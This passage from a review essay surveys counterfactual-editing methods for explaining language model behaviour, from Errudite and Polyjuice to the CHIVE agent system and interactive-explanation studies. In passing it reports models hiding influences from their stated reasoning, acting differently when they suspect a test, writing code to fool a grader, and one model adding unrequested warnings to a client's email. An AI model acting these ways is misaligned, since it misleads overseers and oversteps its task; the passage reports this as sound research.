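She then tries an edit that *should* change the answer. According to the authors, doctors should not give nitrofurantoin from 37 weeks of pregnancy, so she replaces "22 weeks" with "30 weeks" and "38 weeks" and leaves out the other sentences. At 38 weeks the outcome rate falls below one half in most variants but not all. The model therefore makes some use of the date, but it sometimes still recommends the drug when it could be harmful.

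This example illustrates what supporters of exploration have in mind. The original answer was correct and the scores looked reasonable, so someone who stopped there would have had little cause for concern. Emma found the problems by asking what a doctor would ask, and she recognised them only because she knew the medicine. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the example doesn't show how current models answer medical questions. And since the authors invented Emma and chose her questions, we can't tell whether a real trainee would have thought of them.

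### Eight people try the tool

User studies of the tool come closer to answering that. In 2024, ten people who used ChatGPT regularly but knew nothing about methods for explaining language models used the tool to answer seven questions about the urinary-infection example, such as which segment mattered most according to the system, and how to change the prediction by removing as few words as possible. Nine of the ten got the first question right, and everyone got the next five right. For the last question, they had to find sets of segments sufficient for a consistent answer. All of them found at least one, though some sets included more segments than necessary. These results show that people could read the table after a short introduction, but not that anyone could predict the model's output on a new input, since participants could look up the answers in the table.

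For the revised version, Cheng and colleagues recruited eight people aged 23 to 32 through a university mailing list. All had used language models, and seven already knew some methods for explaining AI. After a demonstration, they had 20 minutes to investigate how GPT-3.5 had answered a question about a Canadian actor in a film with a given release date. The model had to combine three facts from the text: the film *The Con Artist* came out on that date, Donald Sutherland acted in it, and he is Canadian. The evaluator checked whether the response contained "Donald". To discourage the model from using its own knowledge, the prompt and all its variants included an instruction to reply that it didn't know if the information was insufficient.

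The participants thought aloud while they worked out why the model had given its answer, how to get a different one and how much the text could change without affecting the answer. All eight started with the coloured headings. Nearly all then filtered for variants with a different outcome and sorted these by length to find the smallest removal that changed the answer. One participant found this way that removing two seemingly irrelevant segments made the model answer wrongly. Five of the eight also tested their own guesses by filtering for variants that contained everything the model should need or that lacked something essential. They often went back to the full text because it was hard to understand a variant from its coloured cells.

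Afterwards, the participants rated how helpful the tool was on a five-point scale. The averages were highest for answering what-if questions (4.62) and finding out how to get a different answer (4.38). They rated it lower for understanding why the model had answered as it did (3.75) and how much the text could change without affecting the answer (3.62). Two participants found the KernelSHAP scores difficult to interpret. Another said there were too many possible combinations to reach a clear conclusion about how far the text could change.

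Other parts of the display also caused trouble. Two people found the marks for dependencies between segments hard to read, one felt overwhelmed by the grid of cells, and one needed an explanation of the charts showing the spread of outcomes. On average, people rated their confidence in using the system 3.50, lower than the 4.12 they gave for ease of use.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether participants learned more than they would have from a list of scores or from typing their own edits into a chat window. It also had no objective test of understanding. Participants said the tool helped them understand the model, again with an average of 4.12, but Hase and Bansal had already found that people's ratings of an explanation don't predict whether they answer correctly. Miller's review gives a better standard, from the philosopher Michael Scriven, that people who understand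 something should be able to answer new questions about it as well as recall what they have heard. For LLM Analyzer, this would mean closing the table and asking participants to predict the model's answer to an edit they had not seen.

The authors acknowledge most of this. In 2024 they wrote that they had used proxy tasks and had not properly investigated how people interpret such explanations or use them in decisions. In the revised version they describe their evaluation as limited to a small group in an experimental setting, with no real debugging or decision-making. They also say that evaluators are difficult to define for creative writing or complex reasoning, where it may not be clear what to look for in a response. They worry too that more flexibility gives users more decisions to make and so takes more mental effort, which controlled studies of interactive explanations have since measured.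 They recommend more guidance, such as having the system suggest what to try next.

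## The case for testing stated hypotheses over many examples

Emma, the fictional trainee doctor, blamed the model's errors on a missing phrase without checking how often the model answered correctly when the same phrase was missing. Critics of free exploration expect this kind of mistake, because a person who keeps editing and looking will nearly always find some pattern.

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) propose a method for addressing this worry in *Errudite*. They reviewed ten papers on the mistakes of language systems. In those papers, researchers had read samples of 50 to 200 mistakes, frequently less than 5% of the total, and sorted them by hand into supposed causes. Wu and colleagues objected that a label such as "long question" means different things to different readers, and that someone who reads only mistakes can't see how often the model copes with the same difficulty. Researchers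 also rarely removed the supposed cause to see whether the mistake went away. Wu and colleagues propose writing the suspected cause as an exact rule, applying it to the whole dataset, including the examples the model got right, and then editing the cause out of the examples.

### From a suspicion to a count

Errudite is a program for testing hypotheses over many examples. The user writes a query to collect every example with certain properties, then a rewrite rule to edit them all at once. A rewrite rule works like search-and-replace, except that it can refer to a kind of word, such as a verb. The rule "who VERB → what person VERB" changes "Who created" to "What person created", and likewise for any other verb. The program reruns the model on the edited examples, and the user counts how many answers changed.

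The target model was BiDAF, a 2016 system that answers questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by copying a span of its text. One question was "Who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who?" According to the paragraph, John Debney arranged the theme in 1996 and Murray Gold arranged it for the 2005 series. BiDAF answered John Debney. A natural hypothesis is that BiDAF correctly selects a person's name but picks the wrong one, a "distractor". Four of the ten specialists who later tried Errudite proposed a version of this on their own.

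The user can build the query one condition at a time and see how often BiDAF gives exactly the right answer. Each row below the first adds a condition to the row above.

| Examples in the group | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The right answer is a name, date, number or similar item | 80% |
| The paragraph contains another item of the same type | 79% |
| BiDAF's answer is also of that type | 88% |

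A final condition, that BiDAF's answer shares no words with the right one, leaves 192 examples, or 5.7% of all its errors. Anyone who read only these 192 would think the hypothesis confirmed every time. But the table shows that BiDAF is hardly less accurate when the paragraph contains a possible distractor. (The 88% is less impressive than it looks, because the last condition excludes every error in which BiDAF chose the wrong type of item.)

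To test whether distractors caused the errors, Wu and colleagues replaced BiDAF's wrong answer in each of the 192 paragraphs with the symbol "#". BiDAF then gave the right answer in 91 cases, including the one where it switched from John Debney to Murray Gold. In 56 it moved to another wrong answer, almost always one of the right type. In the other 45 it still chose the same spot, even with the "#" there, so something other than the distractor must have caused those errors. Distractors do seem to cause mistakes, but only a small share of BiDAF's total. The 91 corrected answers amount to about 2.7% of all its errors, and adding the 56 brings the share to about 4.4%.

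Even these figures may overstate the support for the hypothesis. BiDAF had answered all 192 examples incorrectly, and the rewrite deleted the answer it had given, so the results could only stay the same or improve. Deleting any wrong answer would make the model use its next choice, which would sometimes be right. A fairer test would also delete wrong answers whose type differs from the correct answer's, and compare how often each kind of deletion led to the right answer.

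A second case shows that an obvious cause can explain only some of the errors. BiDAF failed to say when the chemist John Mayow died, apparently because the software had treated "1641-1679" as a single word. A query found 26 errors that looked similar, and a rule that put spaces around dashes changed 13 of them, but only four of those became correct.

### Ten specialists and one type of error

In the user study, ten people who had built reading-comprehension models spent 90 minutes using Errudite. BiDAF's developers had sorted 50 of its errors by hand, and one of their categories was "imprecise answer boundaries", in which the model copies slightly too much or too little text. The participants read the developers' description of this category and wrote queries to find all such errors in the dataset. They were confident in the results, rating the match 4.8 out of 5 on average, but their groups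 ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. One participant allowed the answer to be off by up to two words at each end, which captured 22.1% of all errors. The participant with the smallest group required a large overlap in words without an exact match.

This is strong evidence against relying on loose descriptions, but weaker evidence for queries, since writing them did not bring the participants to agree. Still, anyone can read two queries and see how they differ. If the participants had labelled errors by hand, all ten might have reported on "boundary errors" without noticing that they meant different things.

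The participants then explored BiDAF freely and reported about two findings each. Building groups like the ones in the table and counting the right answers led those who had believed the distractor hypothesis to reject or revise it. However, the study had no comparison group, and the score of 4.9 out of 5 for Errudite making findings easier to reach is only the participants' own rating. They rated the query language 4.8 for usefulness but the rewrite rules only 3.6, and a few worried that the edits might have unintended side effects.

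### Edits of a named type

Search-and-replace can produce text that nobody would write, such as a paragraph with "#" in place of a name. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, therefore trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the edits. They fine-tuned it on about 186,000 pairs of related sentences, each labelled with the main type of difference between the two. The user gives Polyjuice a sentence and one of eight types of edit, such as negation, deletion or a change of quantity, and can also mark where the change should go. Polyjuice can turn "A dog is embraced by the woman" into "A dog is not embraced by the woman" or "Three dogs are embraced by the woman". Crowd workers thought that a native speaker had probably written 76% to 86% of the edits, depending on the dataset.

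Polyjuice produces too many edits to read, so Wu and colleagues select those that add the most to a feature attribution. They use the attribution's scores to estimate how much each edit should change the prediction, then show the edits for which the estimate is badly wrong. In one example, a model was 98.2% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates. Changing "friend" to "woman" in the second question flipped the prediction, even though "friend" had a low score. Changing "in depression" to "suicidal" did not change it, even though those words had high scores.

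In a study of this model, 13 graduate students who knew about explanation methods saw the scores for an example and tried about six edits of their own. They then predicted the model's answers to six new edits. On the edits the program had selected as surprising, they were wrong 45% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Their own edits had mostly changed the highest-scoring words, so they had learned little about the others. One student changed "help" to "play with", saw the prediction flip, and wrongly expected "find" to flip it too.

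These results suggest that free exploration leaves large gaps even in what well-informed people know about a model. But the error rate is high partly because the program picked edits that contradicted the scores the students had just seen. The study also did not test whether seeing the surprising edits would have helped the students predict the model better.

Wu and colleagues then used Polyjuice to look for errors in a version of RoBERTa, another 2019 model, that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given "A woman is holding a baby by a window", the model correctly answered "neither" for "This woman is looking out the window". It still answered "neither" when "is looking" was changed to "is not looking", but wrongly answered "contradiction" when it was changed to "isn't looking". Judging from this one example, the model seems to treat "not" and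 "n't" differently.

To check, they had Polyjuice negate sentences from 895 examples for which the model had correctly answered "neither". Adding "not" and adding "n't" each changed the answer to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, so the difference in the first example was not part of a general pattern. Replacing a word such as "a" or "the" with "no" changed the answer to "contradiction" 92.8% of the time. Some of these new answers are correct, since "no" can create a real contradiction, so 92.8% is not an error rate. But the effect is large, and a person trying a few edits by hand could easily have missed it.

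### What else an edit changes

The participants who worried about side effects had reason to. Changing "he" to "she" in a medical case changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the wording, and a model may react to any change in wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence in each question instead changed 14.1%. The difference is too small to show that the model was responding to gender.

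Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase of the same size. Let p be the original prompt, p′ the edited prompt and p″ a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. The quantity to test is the average, over all prompts, of

d(p, p′) − d(p, p″)

where d measures how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers move. The sizes have to match because larger paraphrases disturb the model more. When they paraphrased 5% of the text of some medical cases, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers to one question, and when they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%.

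They applied this test to an earlier study that had concluded models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests still showed an effect, all of them involving the smaller of two Llama models and edits that added expressive language, such as exclamations and the word "really". Repeating each prompt would not have caught the problem. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed changes larger than the model's ordinary random variation, but 12 of these 14 were no longer significant in the comparison with paraphrases. The employee at the shop-equipment company controlled for chance by sending each version of the café's message 20 times. To control for wording, she would also need to send paraphrases of the message.

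The test can still detect real effects. In short biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female made Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, slightly less likely to answer "professor". The shift rarely changed the answer, and the researchers found it by looking at the model's scores. An edit that fails the test may still have an effect. The study of gender and style used only 100 patient cases, and a paraphrase may slightly alter the meaning, which makes the comparison too strict.

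### Edits written by current models

Newer language models can rewrite thousands of texts to change one attribute, but they often correct other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was supposed to change. To show the effect, they took film reviews that began with a vowel, added typos, and scored them with a reward model, a model that rates responses and helps to train other models. A review beginning "It wsa great to see" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, as "Great to see", but also fixed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, even though the typos changed too.

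Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o rewrote its own version to begin with a vowel again, "It was great to see", and this also scored −5.6. Both rewritten versions are free of typos, so comparing them gives the expected effect of zero. The method is reliable if the rewriter makes the same kinds of incidental changes in both directions and those changes affect the score separately from the attribute under test.

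In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to test whether models that judge responses favour qualities such as length, vagueness and flattery. To decide when a model's preference was a mistake, they also collected three human preference judgements on each of 100 pairs per quality. Language models acting as judges chose the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

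A second model can also check the edits. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for features that influence decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions without appearing in the model's stated reasoning. For each suspected feature, a language model wrote pairs of applications, one with the feature and one without. GPT-5.2 then rated up to 100 of the pairs on how well they isolated the feature, and the researchers kept the feature only if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5 out of 5. They dropped 235 of 556 features this way. For example, edits meant only to lengthen a résumé also added achievements, and edits meant only to change a school's prestige replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a lower qualification from a community college.

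To check GPT-5.2's ratings, one of the researchers rated 75 pairs independently and came within one point of the model on 80% of them. This is a loose standard, since one point can separate an acceptable pair (rated 4) from an unacceptable one (rated 3). The check is weaker still if the same model writes and judges the edits, a practice that *Truth or Twist?* (2025) describes as increasingly common. However, *VoirDire* (2026) shows mathematically that imperfect rewrites can still give reliable results if their unintended effects are small compared with the intended one.

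Arcuschin and colleagues also partly guard against the paraphrase problem. They count the pairs in which the model accepts only the application with the feature, and those in which it accepts only the one without. If the model is only sensitive to wording, the two counts should be about equal, so only a clear imbalance is evidence of an effect. Comparing the counts doesn't help when a side effect always accompanies the feature. For instance, QwQ-32B's acceptance rate was 4 percentage points higher when résumés mentioned Spanish, although the job description asked for no languages. But one of the added sentences was "Fluent in Spanish and experienced in bilingual education", which also gives the applicant extra experience. A follow-up test suggested that the effect went beyond speaking several languages.

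Changing one detail of a text sometimes means that other details should change too. If the café's card reader had broken last month, there would probably be no queue at the till now. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) builds such consequences into its edits. It specifies which features of a situation influence which others, changes one, works out what follows, and has a language model write the new text. This gives an exact reference for the effect of the change, but only in an artificial world whose rules the researchers wrote. A user should leave the queue in to test how a model responds to the words "last month", but should probably take it out to test how the model treats old faults.

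### Where the hypotheses come from

Each of these tests starts with a hypothesis, and people's hypotheses depend on what they happen to notice. Two participants in the Errudite study started from BiDAF's poor results on "why" questions. One noticed that its answers were too long and changed "why" to "what is the reason that", which improved 19 of 151 answers. The other looked at passages containing "because", removed the word, and found that the answers got worse.

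In *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction*, Wu (2022) concedes that Errudite's handmade filters rely heavily on the user's expertise and are prone to human error. She responds by giving experts automated help, such as Polyjuice's edits and a tool that groups questions by their structure. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) similarly uses a language model to list concepts related to the task, so that testers look beyond their first ideas.

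Arcuschin and colleagues use a language model even to generate the initial hypotheses. They give it 30 applications per task, but none of the target model's decisions, and it lists features that might matter. They then test each feature on up to 2,500 applications. With this method they found the effect of Spanish, which earlier researchers working by hand on the same résumés had not reported.

Separate test examples are also needed because a user who keeps adjusting a query until the result looks striking can't fairly test it on the same examples. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to differences between two models. It uses one set of responses only to suggest hypotheses, then runs a blinded test on a second set to decide which ones hold up, correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

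These safeguards reduce false findings, but they can't reveal a cause that isn't among the hypotheses tested. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method will miss any bias that the language model doesn't generate as a hypothesis, and they suggest adding ideas from human experts.

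## The case for giving the search to AI agents

Arcuschin and colleagues have a language model list its hypotheses in advance. A person who notices an odd answer instead starts from that answer and uses each result to choose the next edit. Karvonen and colleagues give this whole job to an AI agent, a language model that can run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next.

One reason to use agents is the number of runs the search requires. Explaining one odd answer may take a dozen edits, each edit needs dozens of reruns, and a widely used model produces many odd answers. An agent can repeat the process for thousands of prompts, so people only have to read the results.

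Agents may also ease the worry that a test can't reveal a cause nobody thought of. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model will nearly always guess roughly the right cause of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 tries. They took four published cases that researchers had explained with a tool for reading a model's internals, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for the five most likely causes. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases is a small sample, but if good guesses are this easy to get, the hard part is finding out which one is right, which requires experiments.

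### How CHIVE works

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It starts from a large set of prompts, mostly real conversations from a public collection called WildChat, and samples 30 responses to each from the target model. The WildChat evaluation runs used 4,714 prompts per target model.

Claude Opus 4.6 then reads each prompt with all its responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is, from 1 to 5. A behaviour passes if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of the responses. Opus also writes the evaluator, a yes/no question about a single response. CHIVE keeps this question fixed so the agent can't redefine the behaviour to suit its theory.

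This screening step took the researchers more manual work than any other. When Opus had only written criteria, it flagged uninteresting behaviours that were too similar, so the researchers reviewed its choices over many rounds and built a pool of 185 examples to guide it. "Unexpected" therefore means unexpected to Opus, guided by the taste of a few researchers. An unexpected behaviour also isn't necessarily wrong. In one flagged case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", which is arguably a fair reading of the prompt. The 30% minimum also excludes rare failures, which may be the ones a company most needs to know about.

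In the third step, an agent edits the prompt, collects a new batch of responses, checks how the outcome rate changed and chooses its next edit. It runs 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour for evaluation data and about 5 to 8 for training data, where each batch has only ten responses. Some experiments test rival explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes/no question for every response.

Finally, another copy of Opus 4.6 acts as a judge and scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. It checks whether the question captures the behaviour, whether each edit matches its description, and whether the experiments isolate the cause. Evaluation data must average at least 8 over five readings. Because the judge and the agent are the same model, the judge may well miss what the agent missed.

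An investigation costs about $1.90 in Opus fees when the results are for evaluation and $0.90 when they are for training, excluding the cost of running the target model. One training run produced 28,330 investigations for about $26,000. By comparison, the ten specialists who tried Errudite reported about two findings each from a 90-minute session, though they also had to learn the program.

### Why Gemma misread randomNum

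The randomNum error came from a user's request to explain a 50-line animation script. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), multiplying and rounding give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. According to the agent's report, Gemma-3-27B went through these steps correctly and then, in 26 of 30 responses, described the result as lying between min and max. For this call, it gave the range as 2 to 9.

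The agent suspected that the parameter names caused the error, and it tested them in several ways, along with other possible causes. For some edits, its report gives the share of responses without the error, which the table shows as the share with the error.

| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| max and min become a and b | 3% |
| Only max changes, to a | 17% |
| Only min changes, to offset | 7% |
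| max and min become multiplier and offset | 10% |
| max and min become range and offset | 20% |
| max and min become upper and lower | 57% |
| Function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment explains what the parameters do | 73% |
| Prompt asks for bugs in the function | 43% |

Renaming both parameters to a and b would have been enough to show that the names matter. The other edits show that the error mostly depends on having both names together, and that it returns with another pair of names that suggest limits. The rest of the script has little effect, and a clearer comment barely helps.

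The agent's written conclusions are less well supported than its measurements. It lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful, because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But that request halved the error rate. It may only have made Gemma check more carefully, but the experiment can't distinguish that explanation from the one the agent rejected. The evaluator also answers "no" when a response gives no range, so some apparent successes may be responses that left the range out. The agent also writes that the names override Gemma's reasoning. That is a theory about what happens inside the model, and the edits show only that the answer depends on the names.

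Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. They don't treat the explanations as ground truth, and their evaluation uses only the measured rates.

### From experiments to true and false claims

To build a test from these rates, they turn each investigation into up to four claims, at most two of them true and two false. A claim states that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. If r is the outcome rate before the edit and r′ the rate after it, the claim counts as

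true if |r′ − r| ≥ 50 points, and false if |r′ − r| ≤ 15 points.

Renaming the parameters to a and b moved the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. The explanatory comment moved it by only about 14 points, so that claim is false. The request for bugs falls between the thresholds for true and false, and CHIVE discards any claim in that range.

The gap is due to chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time, two batches of 30 responses to the *same* prompt will differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but almost never by 50. False claims about the agent's edits are also harder to spot than false claims about random edits would be, because the agent selected each edit as worth trying.

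The claims then pass through three filters, all of which rely on language models:

- A judge scores how concrete the proposed cause is, from 1 to 4, and claims below 3 drop out. This removes vague patterns, such as a story's hero getting a certain name whenever three unrelated elements are present.
- Another agent receives a description of the edit, carries it out afresh and checks that the result recurs. About 90% of claims survive.
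- A judge that doesn't know the result flags edits that changed more than one thing. Again about 90% survive.

The number of claims about Gemma fell from 4,433 to 1,294, partly because the researchers also balanced the numbers of true and false claims. The concreteness filter removes most of the discarded claims, so the final set over-represents behaviours with concrete causes. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest target, ended up with the fewest claims from the same prompts, and Karvonen and colleagues report that more capable models produce fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. If that trend continues, single edits may explain less and less of the odd behaviour of the most capable models.

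### Reading the model's internals instead

Researchers would not need to run an edit if they could predict its effect by looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features with short labels.

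Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of the tools up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, since this would amount to running the experiment. Each score below is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors.

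| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and both autoencoders made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool.

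In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had found that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and answered correctly.

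As in this case, the tools' outputs nearly always described both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. They also pushed the predictor towards answering "no effect", which lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on true claims and raised it from 74% to 81% on false ones.

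I think the paper's best argument for running edits is the accuracy without tools. A frontier model that reads the whole transcript still misjudges about one edit in four, even after the researchers removed the claims with the vaguest causes.

The test is less conclusive as a verdict on the tools, because every correct answer in it comes from an edit that somebody could run. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, an online summary, co-author Samuel Marks counts the result against the tools but sees more promise for them where clean edits are hard to make. For example, a model may refrain from serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested. Checking this with edits would require a scenario that offers a chance to do serious harm and still looks real. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours CHIVE finds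 are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. Anthropic uses the tools on more sophisticated conduct, such as a model writing code to fool a grader.

### Training models on the results

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own transcript with one claim about an edit and trained it to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims that Opus had produced by investigating that model. They trained Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims it had produced by investigating itself, so its gains can't come from a stronger teacher.

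They then tested both models on a task the training was not designed for. In one version, a user asks whether the writer of a Reddit post behaved badly and adds their own opinion. In the other, a multiple-choice exam question comes with a hint, such as an answer attributed to a professor. After going along with the opinion or hint, the target is asked whether it would have answered differently without it. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, which should be high where the opinion or hint changed the answer and low where it didn't.

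| Who predicts | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Exam hint mattered | Exam hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82 | 9 | 83 | 53 |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67 | 12 | 75 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32 | 3 | 62 | 3 |

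Before training, the small model nearly always said yes, while the large one nearly always said no. Training raised the small model's accuracy on opinions from chance to about 87%, ahead of Opus, though the model still gave too many false alarms about exam hints. The large model improved much less. Its probabilities separate the cases better than its yes/no answers do, but it still nearly always answers no when someone asks whether their opinion swayed its verdict.

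The models also improved on claims from new investigations, including ones built from simulated safety tests instead of ordinary chats. On every such set, both scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 on the 0.5-to-1 scale. They beat it by 0.015 and 0.033 on the unfiltered claims from ordinary chats, mainly because of claims with vague causes.

A model can predict its own behaviour well without introspecting. To test whether introspection was involved, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen3-8B that they had used to train Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. The training seems to have taught general facts about how a model tends to behave, which another model can learn equally well.

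The researchers themselves say that predicting a yes or no has little practical use, because anyone who can ask the question can usually run the edit. A model that could explain its behaviour unprompted would be more useful, so they also trained models to write out the causes of their behaviour and the experiments that would confirm them, but this worked less well. When other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits, weak predictors improved but strong ones got worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had already found that models were unreliable at writing edits that would flip their own answers.

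### Other systems that search by editing

A second group has used CHIVE to make training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes running it on another target, Qwen3.6-27B, with two separate sets of 2,000 prompts and a stricter limit of 10 points for edits that count as having no effect. This shows that the method carries over to a new target, but the group was not trying to check the earlier findings.

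In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) choose an effect first, then search for an edit that produces it. A helper model proposes an edit intended to either flip the target's answer or leave it unchanged, and the target answers both versions of the prompt. If the edit fails, the helper receives the result and revises the edit. This loop is necessary because the helper is often wrong about where the target's decision boundary lies. For long conversations, a helper changes something at a point it picks partway through, and the target replays the rest. Training on the results improved self-prediction in three families of models, again without a consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. Because the system discards edits that never achieve the intended result, its data can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary edit would cross the boundary.

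*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) looks for the parts of a prompt that lead a model's output to show a given trait. A separate classifier detects the trait.

Arcuschin and colleagues look for influences missing from a model's stated reasoning. They report a feature only if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips. For instance, over 2,500 pairs of applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

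They also tested their system on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma-3-27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants, telling it to hide the bias in 40 cases and to state it openly in another 40. The system found 34 of the hidden biases, with the right direction each time, and correctly set aside all the open ones. CHIVE's filters, by contrast, check that an edit's effect recurs, and it can recur reliably even when the edited detail isn't the main cause. However, a bias that comes from a direct instruction may be easier to find than one a model picked up in training.

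### What is left for people

Some investigations still depend on human judgement about which edits to combine. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes several that people carried out, including one of the model Kimi K2.5. Kimi's task was to improve a company's email to investors, but the company's files showed that its main client was using the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning to the email.

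The researchers read the model's reasoning, listed its possible motives and edited the files to remove them one at a time. Taking out the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, and only removing several motives together lowered it to about 3%. Moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden had an effect only once the stronger motives were gone, so a search that tried each change separately would have missed it. CHIVE's agent can try combinations, but the filter for single changes would remove them from the final claims.

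The researchers call such edits by far their most effective way of checking a hypothesis, though they find it hard to know what an edit really changes. When they varied the email's recipient, the rate ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for its landlords. They took this as evidence that the model's decisions depend on whether the recipient has money at stake as well as on ethics, but changing the recipient also changes the email's purpose.

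Leaving people to read the results assumes that reading them helps. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this, since the predictors in their experiments were all language models. Nobody yet knows whether a person who reads a few dozen of CHIVE's reports can predict Gemma any better, or would pick out the same behaviours as worth fixing. In AdaTest, a testing tool from 2022, the user decides what is worth fixing by choosing which of a language model's suggested tests to pursue.

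People who test AI systems for a living may not accept an agent's findings at face value. The practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to know why an agent had chosen particular probes, whether its suggestions were becoming repetitive, and how far they could rely on the model that detected failures. The study recommends recording which version of each agent and prompt an audit used, and re-evaluating the agents periodically. Without such records, a company that finds fewer failures this year than last can't tell whether the model has improved or the agent has got worse at finding them.

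## The sceptical case that control adds effort without understanding

Sceptics doubt that choosing the edits teaches a person anything that reading the results would not. Imagine that one group of people gets a page explaining a model's prediction, another group gets the same page plus sliders for changing the input, and the slider group does better on a test. The slider group may have done better just because it had more examples to learn from, since every move of a slider produced a prediction that the other group never saw. A longer page might have worked equally well, so the tool's designers could be wrong to credit interaction.

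Kölmel and colleagues find this flaw in many earlier comparisons, which therefore can't show whether people gained from controlling the tool or from the extra information that came with it. They add that control takes up attention. Someone using a set of sliders has to learn what each one does and work out which of her changes caused which result, while also trying to understand the model. She may learn to use the tool well without understanding much about how the model works.

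If the sceptics are right on both counts, interactive tools should beat static ones in an ordinary comparison but lose that advantage when users of both can get the same information.

### A classifier with nameless features

To test this, Kölmel and colleagues trained a classifier on invented data. Each data point had five numbers, labelled A to E, and the classifier predicted a yes/no outcome, F. A, B and C influenced F, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on F. Because the features were only letters, participants could not rely on general knowledge to score well, as they could have with features such as income and debt.

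The 64 participants were students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe, about half of them in computer science. Most knew something about AI but little or nothing about methods for explaining it. They had 30 minutes to work out how the features were connected. They could select any of ten data points and press a button to see ten counterfactuals with the opposite prediction.

The program searched for versions x′ of the data point x with the lowest value of

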